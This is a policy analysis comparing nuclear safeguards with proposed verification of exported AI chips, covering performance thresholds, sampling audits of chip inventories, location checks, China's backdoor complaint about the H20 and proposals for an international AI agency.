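Chip rules use performance thresholds, which become outdated within a few years. In October 2022, as McGuire explains in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the United States banned exports to China of chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which was released in 2020. The A100 has a TPP, BIS's measure of chip performance, of about 5,000. Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950, has a TPP of about 8,000, based on specifications from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. A condition on A100-class chips would now cover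 a level of performance that Chinese buyers can get from a domestic supplier.

BIS avoided part of this problem in its remote-access rule by setting the threshold in total computing power. The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100 chips but only about 220 of Nvidia's newer B300s, so fewer chips are needed to reach it as chips improve. However, the limit doesn't adjust as developers use more computing power for training. McGuire estimates that the computing power used for a leading training run has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. If that continued for two years, 12 million TPP would be about an eighteenth as large, relative to a leading run, as it is now.

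Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let a developer get the same result with less computing power. Baker therefore wants any threshold updated to keep covering high-risk work. A regulator would have to revise its rules every year or so to do that, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group once went thirteen years without updating its list.

### Counting chips

Nuclear material accounting carries over well to chips. Each chip is a separate object that can have its own number and secret key, whereas material in a reprocessing plant can get stuck in pipes or lost as scrap. Accounting for chips in a data centre is therefore more like counting fuel assemblies in a store.

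An auditor doesn't have to check every chip. Suppose a data centre declares 10,000 chips but has secretly sold 500 of them, or 5 per cent. The chance that a random sample of *n* chips misses every gap is about:

0.95ⁿ

With 59 checks that chance falls below 5 per cent, so the auditor would probably find at least one missing chip. If the owner had sold only 100 chips, the auditor would need about 300 checks for the same confidence. Without the key, an owner could put a dummy or a cheaper chip in the empty slot, much as a reactor operator might use dummy fuel.

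Baker argued in 2023 that inspectors could adapt nuclear accounting to chips. His rough calculations suggested that the inspections would cost about the same as nuclear ones or less, provided the rules covered only very large-scale training in data centres. The number of chips has grown a great deal since then, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce 5.9 million in 2026. Sampling helps inspectors cope with this growth, because the number of chips they need to check depends mainly on the share missing and hardly at all on the size of the data centre.

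The IAEA can plan its visits around a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which for plutonium is 8 kg. Chip inspectors have no equivalent agreed number of missing chips that should cause alarm, and any such number would soon need changing.

### Copying a model out of the data centre

Chip-based verification has no counterpart to the nuclear system's control over what reactors produce. Under the American principle of "pursuit", inspectors could follow plutonium from the reactor to the reprocessing plant.

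A trained model is a file of numbers. A model with a trillion numbers at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so an inspector who worked out a material balance for the data centre would find the same chips and files as before. The copy can run on other chips elsewhere, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

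A supplier could still write a contract claiming rights over every model trained on its chips, as the United States claimed rights over plutonium, but it would have no way of finding copies of those models. Any check on a model therefore has to happen before or during training, while the developer still needs thousands of chips in one place.

### Using chips from another country

The parallel also fails for remote use. A foreign government that wants the plutonium in a reactor has to take delivery of it, which gives inspectors and border guards a chance to notice, but a foreign customer can use a data centre while only data crosses the border. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can rent capacity in another jurisdiction to get round checks based on where chips are or where they were shipped.

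The board's brief describes a possible remedy that relies on the data centre's operator. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the operator would confirm the notification before providing the computing power. The requirement would at first apply only to large training runs. The board considers the scheme technically feasible.

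Having data-centre operators check their customers would resemble a bank's customer checks more than a reactor inspection, and it would depend on the operators being honest. In 1965, the Atomic Energy Commission's staff assumed that a government might cheat with the help of a plant's own managers. A state that ran its own data centres could do the same, so rival governments would still need someone to check the operator.

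### What a chip needs after the sale

Most power reactors need new fuel every year or two. A supplier that withholds it can eventually shut the plant down, although the buyer may have a stockpile or find another seller, as India did for Tarapur.

A chip needs only electricity and software that the owner already has. If its maker refused to supply updates, repairs and spare parts, a large data centre would gradually lose capacity as chips failed, but most of the chips would go on working for years. The maker's main leverage is the next generation of chips. If the computing power behind leading models keeps doubling every six months, a developer that can't buy new chips will have, relative to those models, a sixteenth of the computing power it had two years earlier. Losing access to new chips is therefore a serious threat to a company trying to build the best model in the world, but it matters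 little to a government that already has enough chips for what it wants to do.

Engineers could create something closer to a fuel supply. rebuilding.tech's policy proposal, *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, suggests licences that the exporter renews periodically and that work without an internet connection. If a chip's licence lapsed, for example because someone had moved the chip to a forbidden country, it would run much more slowly or exchange data with other chips at a reduced rate. According to the proposal, some of these features will probably need years of research before they are secure.

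So the parallel fails for the chips companies sell now, though it might partly hold for future ones. Congress has shown little interest in such licences. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, the draft Chip Security Act prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process.

### From location to what was trained

Verification carries over to chips only in part. A chip auditor, like a nuclear inspector, can report that everything is where it should be, but the auditor's report doesn't show how the chips are being used. CSIS points out that a chip in Singapore might be used by an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

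Other kinds of evidence would say more about use. The table draws on the options in the UN board's brief.

| Evidence | What it could establish | What it would leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Timed signal from the chip | The chip is within a certain distance of a server | Who is using it, and for what |
| Tamper-detecting power meter | How much energy the chip uses over time | What it is computing |
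| Monitor on the links between chips | How chips communicate over time | Which model they are working on |
| Confidential computing | The result of an agreed test on a model the examiner can't see | Whether the developer has another model that it didn't submit |
| Mechanism inside a future chip | In principle, any agreed property of the computation | Whether a state could defeat it |

The newest chips already support confidential computing, which lets an examiner run test questions on a developer's model without either party seeing what the other supplied. Both can read the code that runs the test, and both learn the result. The board doubts that this protection would hold against every method available to a state.

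Power meters and link monitors could be added to existing data centres. Together they might help an inspector distinguish one large training run from thousands of small jobs, because chips training a single model constantly exchange data. But they couldn't show whether the model was being trained for a harmless purpose or a dangerous one, such as attacking computer networks.

### A country with 60,000 tagged chips and 40,000 others

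Suppose a country has imported 60,000 chips with verification tags and has 40,000 domestic chips without them. An item-specific rule would let inspectors account for the imported chips but give them no right to ask about the rest. A full-scope rule would require the government to declare all 100,000. A server couldn't verify the domestic chips' identity, so inspectors would have to count them on site and compare the total with the manufacturer's production records.

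The item-specific rule covers 60 per cent of the chips, but the share of computing power it covers depends on the kind of chip. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, or about 0.59 of an H100 per chip. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips will equal about 23 million H100s, or about 3.9 per chip. The H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for China, has about a sixth of an H100's processing power.

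| Tagged imports | Untagged domestic chips | Tagged share by number | Tagged share by computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 average Nvidia chips | 40,000 | 60% | 91% |
| 60,000 H20s | 40,000 | 60% | about 30% |
| 60,000 average Nvidia chips | 200,000 | 23% | 66% |
| 60,000 average Nvidia chips | 400,000 | 13% | 50% |

A full-scope rule would cover everything in each row, as long as the declaration was complete. Under an item-specific rule, half the country's computing power would be outside inspection once it had about 400,000 domestic chips. If each domestic chip became twice as powerful, about 200,000 would be enough. Huawei promises roughly that improvement with each new generation, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

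Even 91 per cent coverage may be too little, because the uninspected chips could still be enough to do what the agreement forbids. The 40,000 uninspected domestic chips in the first row equal about 23,600 H100s, about thirty times the amount that BIS treats as significant in its remote-access rule. The imported chips could also take over the country's ordinary commercial work and free the domestic ones for secret training, just as imported uranium can free a country's own uranium for weapons.

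This is already a practical problem only in China. Baptista and Pan report in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* that suppliers shipped about 2 million AI chips there in the first half of 2026. Nvidia accounted for 678,000, or 34 per cent, and Huawei for 572,000, or 28 per cent. Even if every Nvidia chip had carried a tag, inspectors with item-specific rights could have tracked only about a third of the new chips. The figures come from the market research firm IDC, which didn't specify the Nvidia models, so the share by computing power is unknown.

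In December 2025 McGuire's middle estimate of Huawei's 2026 output was 1 million chips, and his deliberately aggressive estimate was 2 million. The IDC figure suggests the middle estimate was slightly too low, since Huawei would pass it if the second half of the year only matched the first. Growth after that depends heavily on high-bandwidth memory, which China still makes in small quantities. Epoch AI thinks that if Huawei had to use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028, measured in computing power.

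That is a tiny share of world production, but it can still fill a large data centre. The Straits Times reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at one site in Inner Mongolia to run its models. An American tagging rule would not cover any of them.

Under a full-scope rule, a government could still leave a data centre out of its declaration. The full-scope nuclear agreements of the 1970s had the same weakness. Baker collects several explanations from experts, though he notes that there is little evidence for them. Negotiators apparently expected national intelligence agencies to find secret plants and thought that most countries couldn't build a complete fuel cycle. They also believed that governments would refuse wider access, and the IAEA had no good way to look for hidden sites. Few countries can make their own chips today, so the drafters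 of a chip agreement might make a similar assumption, but China is already an exception.

### Whether strict terms drive buyers to rivals

Critics of chip mandates argue that buyers who dislike American conditions will go to another supplier, leaving the United States with less business and less control. The nuclear trade is a fair test of this argument because the United States lost its dominance of that trade after the mid-1970s, about when it tightened its terms. At the start of the 1970s, it enriched nearly all the uranium that non-communist countries bought abroad for power reactors.

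Much of the loss had other causes. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuge plants together. The Soviet Union signed its first contract to enrich uranium for France in 1971, and France and its partners founded their own enrichment company, Eurodif, in 1973. In July 1974, nearly four years before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, the Atomic Energy Commission stopped taking new enrichment orders because its plants had no spare capacity, and it made some existing contracts conditional, including Brazil's. This did a lot to convince customers that American supplies were unreliable. American enrichment also became more expensive, because the plants used an old process that consumed enormous amounts of electricity.

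Reactor sales followed a similar course. French and West German companies had learned the business by building American designs under licence, and by the mid-1970s they were competing for export orders. Electricity demand grew more slowly after the 1973 oil shock, so there were fewer orders. American manufacturers also lost their home market, as US utilities cancelled dozens of reactors and ordered no new ones for about three decades after 1978.

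Suppliers did lose some sales because of their safeguards policies. In the clearest case, Argentina chose a West German reactor, Atucha 2, over a reportedly cheaper Canadian offer in 1979, largely because Canada insisted on full-scope safeguards and West Germany did not. The American law of 1978 also gave existing customers a reason to look elsewhere or, like Argentina, to enrich their own uranium. But South Korea accepted the American terms and was still ordering American reactors in the 1980s. Strict conditions probably drove away mainly buyers who objected strongly and had another seller. They explain only a small part of the American decline.

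Former congressman Todd Tiahrt makes the argument for chips in Townhall, a conservative opinion site. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by advertising satellites with no American parts, and Congress took nearly 15 years to reform the rules. He sees the Chip Security Act and two related bills as the same mistake, and points to Huawei's growing sales in China.

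Huawei's sales are poor evidence about tagging. Dünya's *Nvidia Çin'de kan kaybediyor* puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 55 per cent for the whole of 2025 and 34 per cent for the first half of 2026, but warns against treating periods of different lengths as a yearly trend. No law required chips to carry tags in either period. The United States was restricting sales of Nvidia's best chips, while China was promoting its own suppliers and making companies seek approval to import the chips Nvidia could still sell. The figures show what happens when a supplier refuses to sell and a large buyer is determined to become self-sufficient.

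The satellite example is closer in that a statutory requirement is hard to correct, because only Congress can change it. But the 1998 rules required export approval for anything containing controlled American parts, a much heavier burden than an occasional signal from a chip. CSIS estimates that Nvidia could add location checks with a firmware update costing under $1 million, plus $2.5–12.5 million a year for a network of servers. By comparison, designing an advanced AI chip costs more than $500 million.

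CSIS thinks the loss of trust would be a bigger drawback than the expense of the technology. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, citing claims that the chip could reveal its location or be disabled remotely. Nvidia denied this. The episode shows that even the suspicion of a tag can cause trouble, although China also had an interest in making American chips look risky. CSIS adds that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying American F-35 fighters, partly because of American control over the software.

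Buyers outside China would need another supplier to avoid a US condition on chips. Huawei is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times, but production bottlenecks limit what it could offer. CSIS suggests that companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel might benefit, but concedes that their products might not be technically better. In 1975 West Germany could offer Brazil eight complete nuclear power stations, but no supplier outside the United States can now offer a comparable volume of leading AI chips. A light condition such as a location check is therefore unlikely to reduce US sales much in the next few years.

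The risk grows if rivals catch up or the terms become much stricter. A chip that stopped working whenever the US government withheld a licence would give even friendly governments good reason to pay for an alternative.

The rebuilding.tech proposal tries to reduce this risk by letting companies buy more chips if the chips are tagged. In certain countries, each company could import the equivalent of 200 H100s a year without a licence, or up to 1,700 if the chips had certified security features. The United States attracted nuclear buyers in a similar way in the 1950s, with grants and cheap fuel. However, a government can offer easier access only where it has restricted access, and the licensing exemption that the plan would have amended became irrelevant when BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule.

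### What researchers have concluded

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the tools the IAEA uses to evaluate a country's nuclear programme. For each tool, Krawec looked for an equivalent that could apply to models or computing power, then judged how technically and politically difficult it would be, whether it would need international cooperation, and how long it would take. The paper does not address the widely debated question of whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI".

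She discusses three of the tools in detail. She rates a public database of open sources as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission. The IAEA's version searches automatically for news, scientific articles and company announcements, and analysts correct the results by hand. She gives voluntary reporting a medium rating. AI developers already publish "system cards" describing a new model's abilities and risks, but they decide what to include.

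Krawec gives a low rating to the closest match to nuclear accounting, a detailed inventory of the hardware in each data centre, because it would need a central body with the power to demand it. A country that exports chips could supply some of that power by attaching conditions to its exports, as the United States did in its nuclear agreements before the IAEA was ready, but these conditions would not cover chips made elsewhere.

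The ratings are one researcher's judgements, and nobody has tested the proposed tools. The high rating for open sources calls for some caution because Krawec attributes the IAEA's success to comparing several sources of information, including what governments declare and what inspectors find. A database of public reports could be useful from the first day, but without declarations to compare it with, it would mostly contain what companies chose to announce.

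Baker's 2023 report was an early and more optimistic statement of the case. He listed the objections that governments had raised to nuclear inspection, such as secrecy, cost and a lack of legal authority, and asked whether each would be worse for chips. He concluded that with enough preparation they would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators had overcome. The Soviet Union and the United States, for example, had told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. But that preparation included a secure, affordable way to check what chips had been doing without exposing the owner's secrets, which a location check doesn't provide.

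His method shows well that familiar political obstacles need not be fatal. Because it starts from a list of nuclear objections, it is less suited to problems that nuclear inspectors never had, such as customers abroad using chips remotely, or someone copying a model's weights without removing the original.

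## Whether chip conditions could be accepted and handed over as nuclear safeguards were

Even if engineers can build a reliable chip check, other governments will still have to accept it, and they will care who runs it. The United States inspected foreign reactors itself for years before it began handing inspections over to the IAEA in 1963. Six factors made that handover easier, and most of them are missing for chips.

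| What helped in the 1960s | Position for chips in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An international body already existed | Missing |
| Suppliers and buyers had a common technical standard | Missing, though some parts exist |
| The rival superpower came round | Missing |
| The supplier could refuse to renew | Present for most buyers, weak against China |
| The supplier opened some of its own plants | Missing |
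| The supplier kept its old rights in reserve | Present, but a cause of suspicion |

### No agency and no common standard

When Japan signed the first trilateral agreement, the IAEA was six years old and had a small inspectorate. No such agency exists for chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's notification scheme for large training runs allows for "a designated international body", but governments have not designated one. The nearest candidate is a network of government AI institutes, which ten countries and the European Union agreed to form in 2024. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that an "International AI Agency" could grow out of it. But the institutes mainly test models, not hardware, and China was not among the founders.

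The IAEA also had common rules from 1961, so a buyer knew roughly what inspectors would do. For chips, governments would have to agree on which chips to cover, what counts as proof of a chip's location or use, and who runs the servers that receive it.

American export rules already define the relevant chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think the October 2023 definition worked, since buyers who had been using legal loopholes then turned to smuggling. But one government wrote that definition, and BIS can change it without the buyers' consent.

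There is less to build on for the servers that would check chips' locations. CSIS objected that the trusted server network needed for the Chip Security Act's location checks did not yet exist. TRT World reported before the release of Nvidia's tool that it relies on delays in communication with servers Nvidia runs. CSIS wants the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology to review the technology with industry and allies before the government requires it. That review could give suppliers a common standard, but many buyers would have no part in writing it.

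A chip standard would not need everyone's agreement at the start. India and the Soviet Union opposed the IAEA's 1961 rules, and the United States began its transfers under those rules anyway.

### Why China is not in the Soviet Union's position

The Soviet Union ended most of the resistance to IAEA safeguards when it switched to supporting them in 1963. It gave up little by doing so, because it did not depend on American reactors and kept inspectors out of its own plants until the 1980s. It also wanted inspectors in West Germany.

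China is the main country from which the United States is trying to keep its best chips, so supporting the American conditions would mean supporting checks aimed at its own companies. China might be more willing to support checks on data centres in other countries, especially if it became a large chip exporter with its own supplies to protect. That would be closer to the Soviet case.

Other countries may be easier to bring in. According to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led AI framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. So governments with very poor relations may both join a supplier's arrangement when they want what it offers, although joining a diplomatic framework is much easier than admitting inspectors.

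### What the United States can withhold and what it has opened

The United States persuaded Israel and Turkey to accept IAEA inspectors by renewing its agreements with them for short periods. A chip sale has no expiry date, but Belfield thinks a supplier can keep demanding compliance because buyers need each new generation of chips.

This argument works for a cloud company in Malaysia or the Gulf that wants to stay competitive. It is weak against China, because a supplier cannot threaten to withhold what it already refuses to sell. The United States would have to offer China something first. Belfield defends his own proposal on related grounds, saying it would at least give China a way to regain access if inspectors could verify its assurances.

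Aarne and Petrie, like the rebuilding.tech proposal, suggest renewable operating licences as a technical substitute for an expiring agreement. These licences would restore much of the leverage that reactor fuel gave suppliers, but would also let somebody outside a country shut down its data centres.

The United States has also not opened its own data centres to foreign inspectors, as it opened four small reactors to the IAEA in 1962. The proposed tags are for exports. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren as saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". A cheap first step would be to let auditors from several countries practise counting chips at an American data centre. Like the inspections at the Yankee power station, this would prove little about American behaviour, but it would show other governments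 what an inspection involves.

The United States could hand chip checks to an international body and easily keep the right to refuse export licences if the checks failed. In the nuclear agreements, the right it kept in reserve was mostly a right to send American inspectors back. If it kept a secret key or control over a chip's internal software, it would have a working capability inside another country's data centre. Stronger protection against a failed handover would therefore give other governments less reason to believe that the United States had handed anything over.

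### Complaints about the 2025 country tiers

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, sorted every country into three groups. A small group of close American allies faced almost no restrictions, while countries under an American arms embargo faced the tightest (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Countries in the large middle group, including India and 17 of the European Union's 27 members, faced limits on how many advanced chips they could import.

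On the day the United States announced the rule, European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about the restrictions on some member states. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Turkel, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, names Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania among the NATO allies that reacted to the rule. He adds that American critics, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, considered the system unrealistic and unenforceable.

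This resembles the old complaint that suppliers made exceptions for their friends, but the effect on Europe would have been the opposite. In 1958 the United States let Euratom inspect itself partly to strengthen European unity, whereas the 2025 Diffusion Rule would have treated Germany and Poland differently even though goods move freely between them. India received the largest exception in the nuclear system in 2008, but the rule did not include it among the closest allies.

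Countries in the middle group also objected more to limits on how much they could buy than to inspection, whereas India in 1960 could have bought reactors if it had let inspectors in.

The Trump administration signalled in May 2025 that it would repeal the rule, but American chip companies had also opposed it, so it is unclear how much these protests achieved. The episode shows that ranking countries can offend allies before anyone has to comply with the rule.

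### China's backdoor complaint

The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over its H20 chip. According to the statement reproduced in Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025), the regulator acted under China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. It told Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor security risks" and submit supporting documents. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to get into or control a device.

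The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Xinhua (2025), China's state news agency, also mentioned American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to have tracking functions. The Chip Security Act was then only a bill, but the proposal had already helped to create suspicion of chips that were not subject to it.

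Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors giving anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025). The regulator's public statement included no technical evidence that the H20 had a backdoor.

West Germany and Japan had similar fears about industrial espionage in the 1960s, and India feared for its independence. The IAEA could address some of these fears with rules about inspectors, such as a government's right to reject one, and the host country knew when an inspector had left.

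Such rules do not work for a mechanism inside a chip. The mechanism stays in the data centre, someone abroad may be able to access it at any time, and the host cannot observe what it does. A nuclear inspector could report a reactor to the IAEA but could not switch it off. A chip with a remote shutdown function could stop working during a crisis, perhaps along with every other chip of its type in the country.

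A location check does not need a shutdown function, but a buyer cannot easily confirm that the chip has no hidden functions. Aarne and Petrie warn that reviewers may miss a subtle weakness that a designer inserted deliberately, and they cite suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards in this way. The UN Scientific Advisory Board concludes that several countries would have to audit the hardware and software for anyone to be confident that they contained no backdoor.

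Even if the accusation against the H20 was unreasonable, the fear would be reasonable, and a government friendly to the United States could share it.

### Beijing's response to the 2026 bills

In July 2026 the US Senate was preparing to put the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act into its defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports the response of Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington. He said China firmly rejected the "negative content" about it, told the United States to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies", and warned that arbitrarily disrupting supply chains served nobody's interest. By November Beijing had denounced the three bills repeatedly, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

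Liu's complaint resembles the one developing countries made about the Nuclear Suppliers Group, that a few suppliers were using their control of a technology to hold others back. One of the bills, the Match Act, gives the complaint some extra force because it would require American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, whereas the nuclear suppliers adopted their guidelines by consensus and France could refuse.

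The statement is poor evidence of what China thinks about verification, because it covered all three bills together and two of them are mainly about refusing to sell. Homi Bhabha told the IAEA in 1960 that India accepted the principle of safeguards but objected to whom they covered. In his reported remarks, Liu did not say whether China would accept chip checks that also applied to the United States.

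### Whether unilateral conditions help or hinder an agreement

People who favour starting with export conditions can point to the order of events in the nuclear case. American inspections came first, the IAEA then took over much the same tasks, and so an inspectorate already existed by the time of the NPT.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine checks on where chips are, who uses them and what for, which BIS, exporters or accredited outside auditors could introduce within about a year. They suggest that these methods could also help monitor future international agreements. Auditing might be the easiest part to hand over, because the same firm could later work for an international body. Reports that go only to Nvidia and BIS would be much less useful to a government that trusts neither.

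Aarne and Petrie also expect export control to be among the earliest uses of hardware checks, partly because many buyers would like to prove they are obeying their licences. Belfield argues that stronger export controls would keep open the option of an international system without committing anyone to it now.

CSIS fears that built-in enforcement could make American chips look like instruments of American regulation abroad. Its main historical example is the Clipper chip, a 1990s American government proposal for encryption hardware whose keys the authorities could obtain. According to CSIS, European and Asian companies promoted the privacy of their alternatives, and American companies lost business. A location check reveals much less than a key to private messages, but the Clipper chip is a closer precedent than a reactor inspection in one respect, because its mechanism was inside the product.

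Some nuclear cases also support this fear. India refused inspectors at CIRUS, Argentina built an enrichment plant after suppliers tightened their terms, and the American law of 1978 did not open India's other plants to inspectors. CSIS adds that Beijing has used earlier American export controls to justify investing heavily in Chinese chip companies such as Biren and Moore Threads. But that investment, like Huawei's sales, followed refusals to sell, so it is poor evidence about the effect of tags.

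Most buyers of American reactors depended on American fuel and accepted inspectors, while countries with their own industry and a strong reason to resist became more self-sufficient. Most chip buyers today are similarly dependent on American supply, but China has its own industry and a strong reason to resist. Export conditions could therefore get much of the world used to chip checks while making an agreement with China harder, which would be a serious problem for any treaty on advanced AI.

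From 1956, the early nuclear agreements included a clause on transferring inspections to an international agency, so buyers knew that American control might be temporary. The main provisions of the Chip Security Act include nothing similar. When the IAEA took over nuclear inspections, it inherited rules and access rights, not American devices inside foreign reactors. A new agency taking over chip verification could write its own inspection manual in a year or two, but it could not redesign millions of chips already in use.

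### What the proposals would hand over

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), the proposal closest in name to Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, proposes that the United States and its allies commit to regulating their most advanced AI systems, sharing the benefits with other countries, and keeping dangerous capabilities from states outside the agreement. A central organisation would set safety standards and could send experts to check how well members applied them. Members would also review one another. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips.

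Under this plan, national governments would still write and enforce their own laws. The organisation would take over the standards and part of the inspection, and members would coordinate export controls under procedures that restrained the most powerful members. The United States would therefore give up some of its freedom to decide alone who gets chips. It would also have to let others examine its regulation of American developers, which goes further than the nuclear handover of 1963.

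O'Keefe does not know whether verification would be affordable or would withstand a determined state, and he notes that arms control bodies are often short of money. He leaves open whether China could join, but thinks that if China stayed out and succeeded in building an independent chip industry, the plan would be seriously weakened.

Belfield's plan copies the nuclear system more closely. His International AI Agency would develop safeguards and monitor whether countries followed them. Under a separate "Secure Chips Agreement", exporting states would refuse large quantities of advanced chips to any country that did not comply. The exporters would keep control of the supply, but which countries could buy would depend on the agency's findings. They could begin with a registry based on reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

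He expects the first members to be American allies, without China, and concedes that critics could call the agreement unfair for the same reasons they criticised the NPT. He also thinks large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes an option in which members would share one list of restricted countries, and an exporter would in effect need a licence from an international authority to sell chips to those countries. The United States never gave the IAEA this power over reactor exports. According to the paper, the arrangement would be hard to protect against a member that later decided to break it.

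Aarne and Petrie propose a secure processor, sealed in with the AI chip, that could prove what the chip had done or stop it from breaking agreed rules. An international body would approve the design, watch the factories and keep a registry of chips and data centres. If two blocs did not trust each other, each could make its own security processor for the device, which would lock if the two processors gave different results, so a backdoor in one would be useless without a matching one in the other.

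The body would also take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a factory had secretly altered *n* devices, the chance of catching at least one would be:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance that sampling catches at least one altered device is about 63 per cent if there are 1,000 of them, about 95 per cent if there are 3,000, and only 0.1 per cent if there is one. Sampling would therefore be better at exposing a plan to train a forbidden model on thousands of altered chips than at stopping someone from stealing a model, which might require only one. So Aarne and Petrie also rely on several other layers of protection.

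The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions another option, a neutral data centre that rival governments build and guard together. This would avoid the argument about whose device to trust, but only for the work that governments agreed to do there.

All these arrangements would need the consent of the states they inspected, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says of the IAEA. The paper considers chip registries, physical inspections, power monitoring and supply-chain controls the methods best suited to a treaty, because they resemble what the IAEA already does.

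The location check would probably be the easiest part to transfer. With suitable cryptography, an international body could run its own servers and confirm a chip's identity from a published key, without holding the secret key inside the chip. Nvidia or another manufacturer would supply the published keys, and the body would report any chip that failed to respond from its expected location. Control over the chip's internal software would be much harder to hand over, because whoever can approve an update may be able to change what the chip does.
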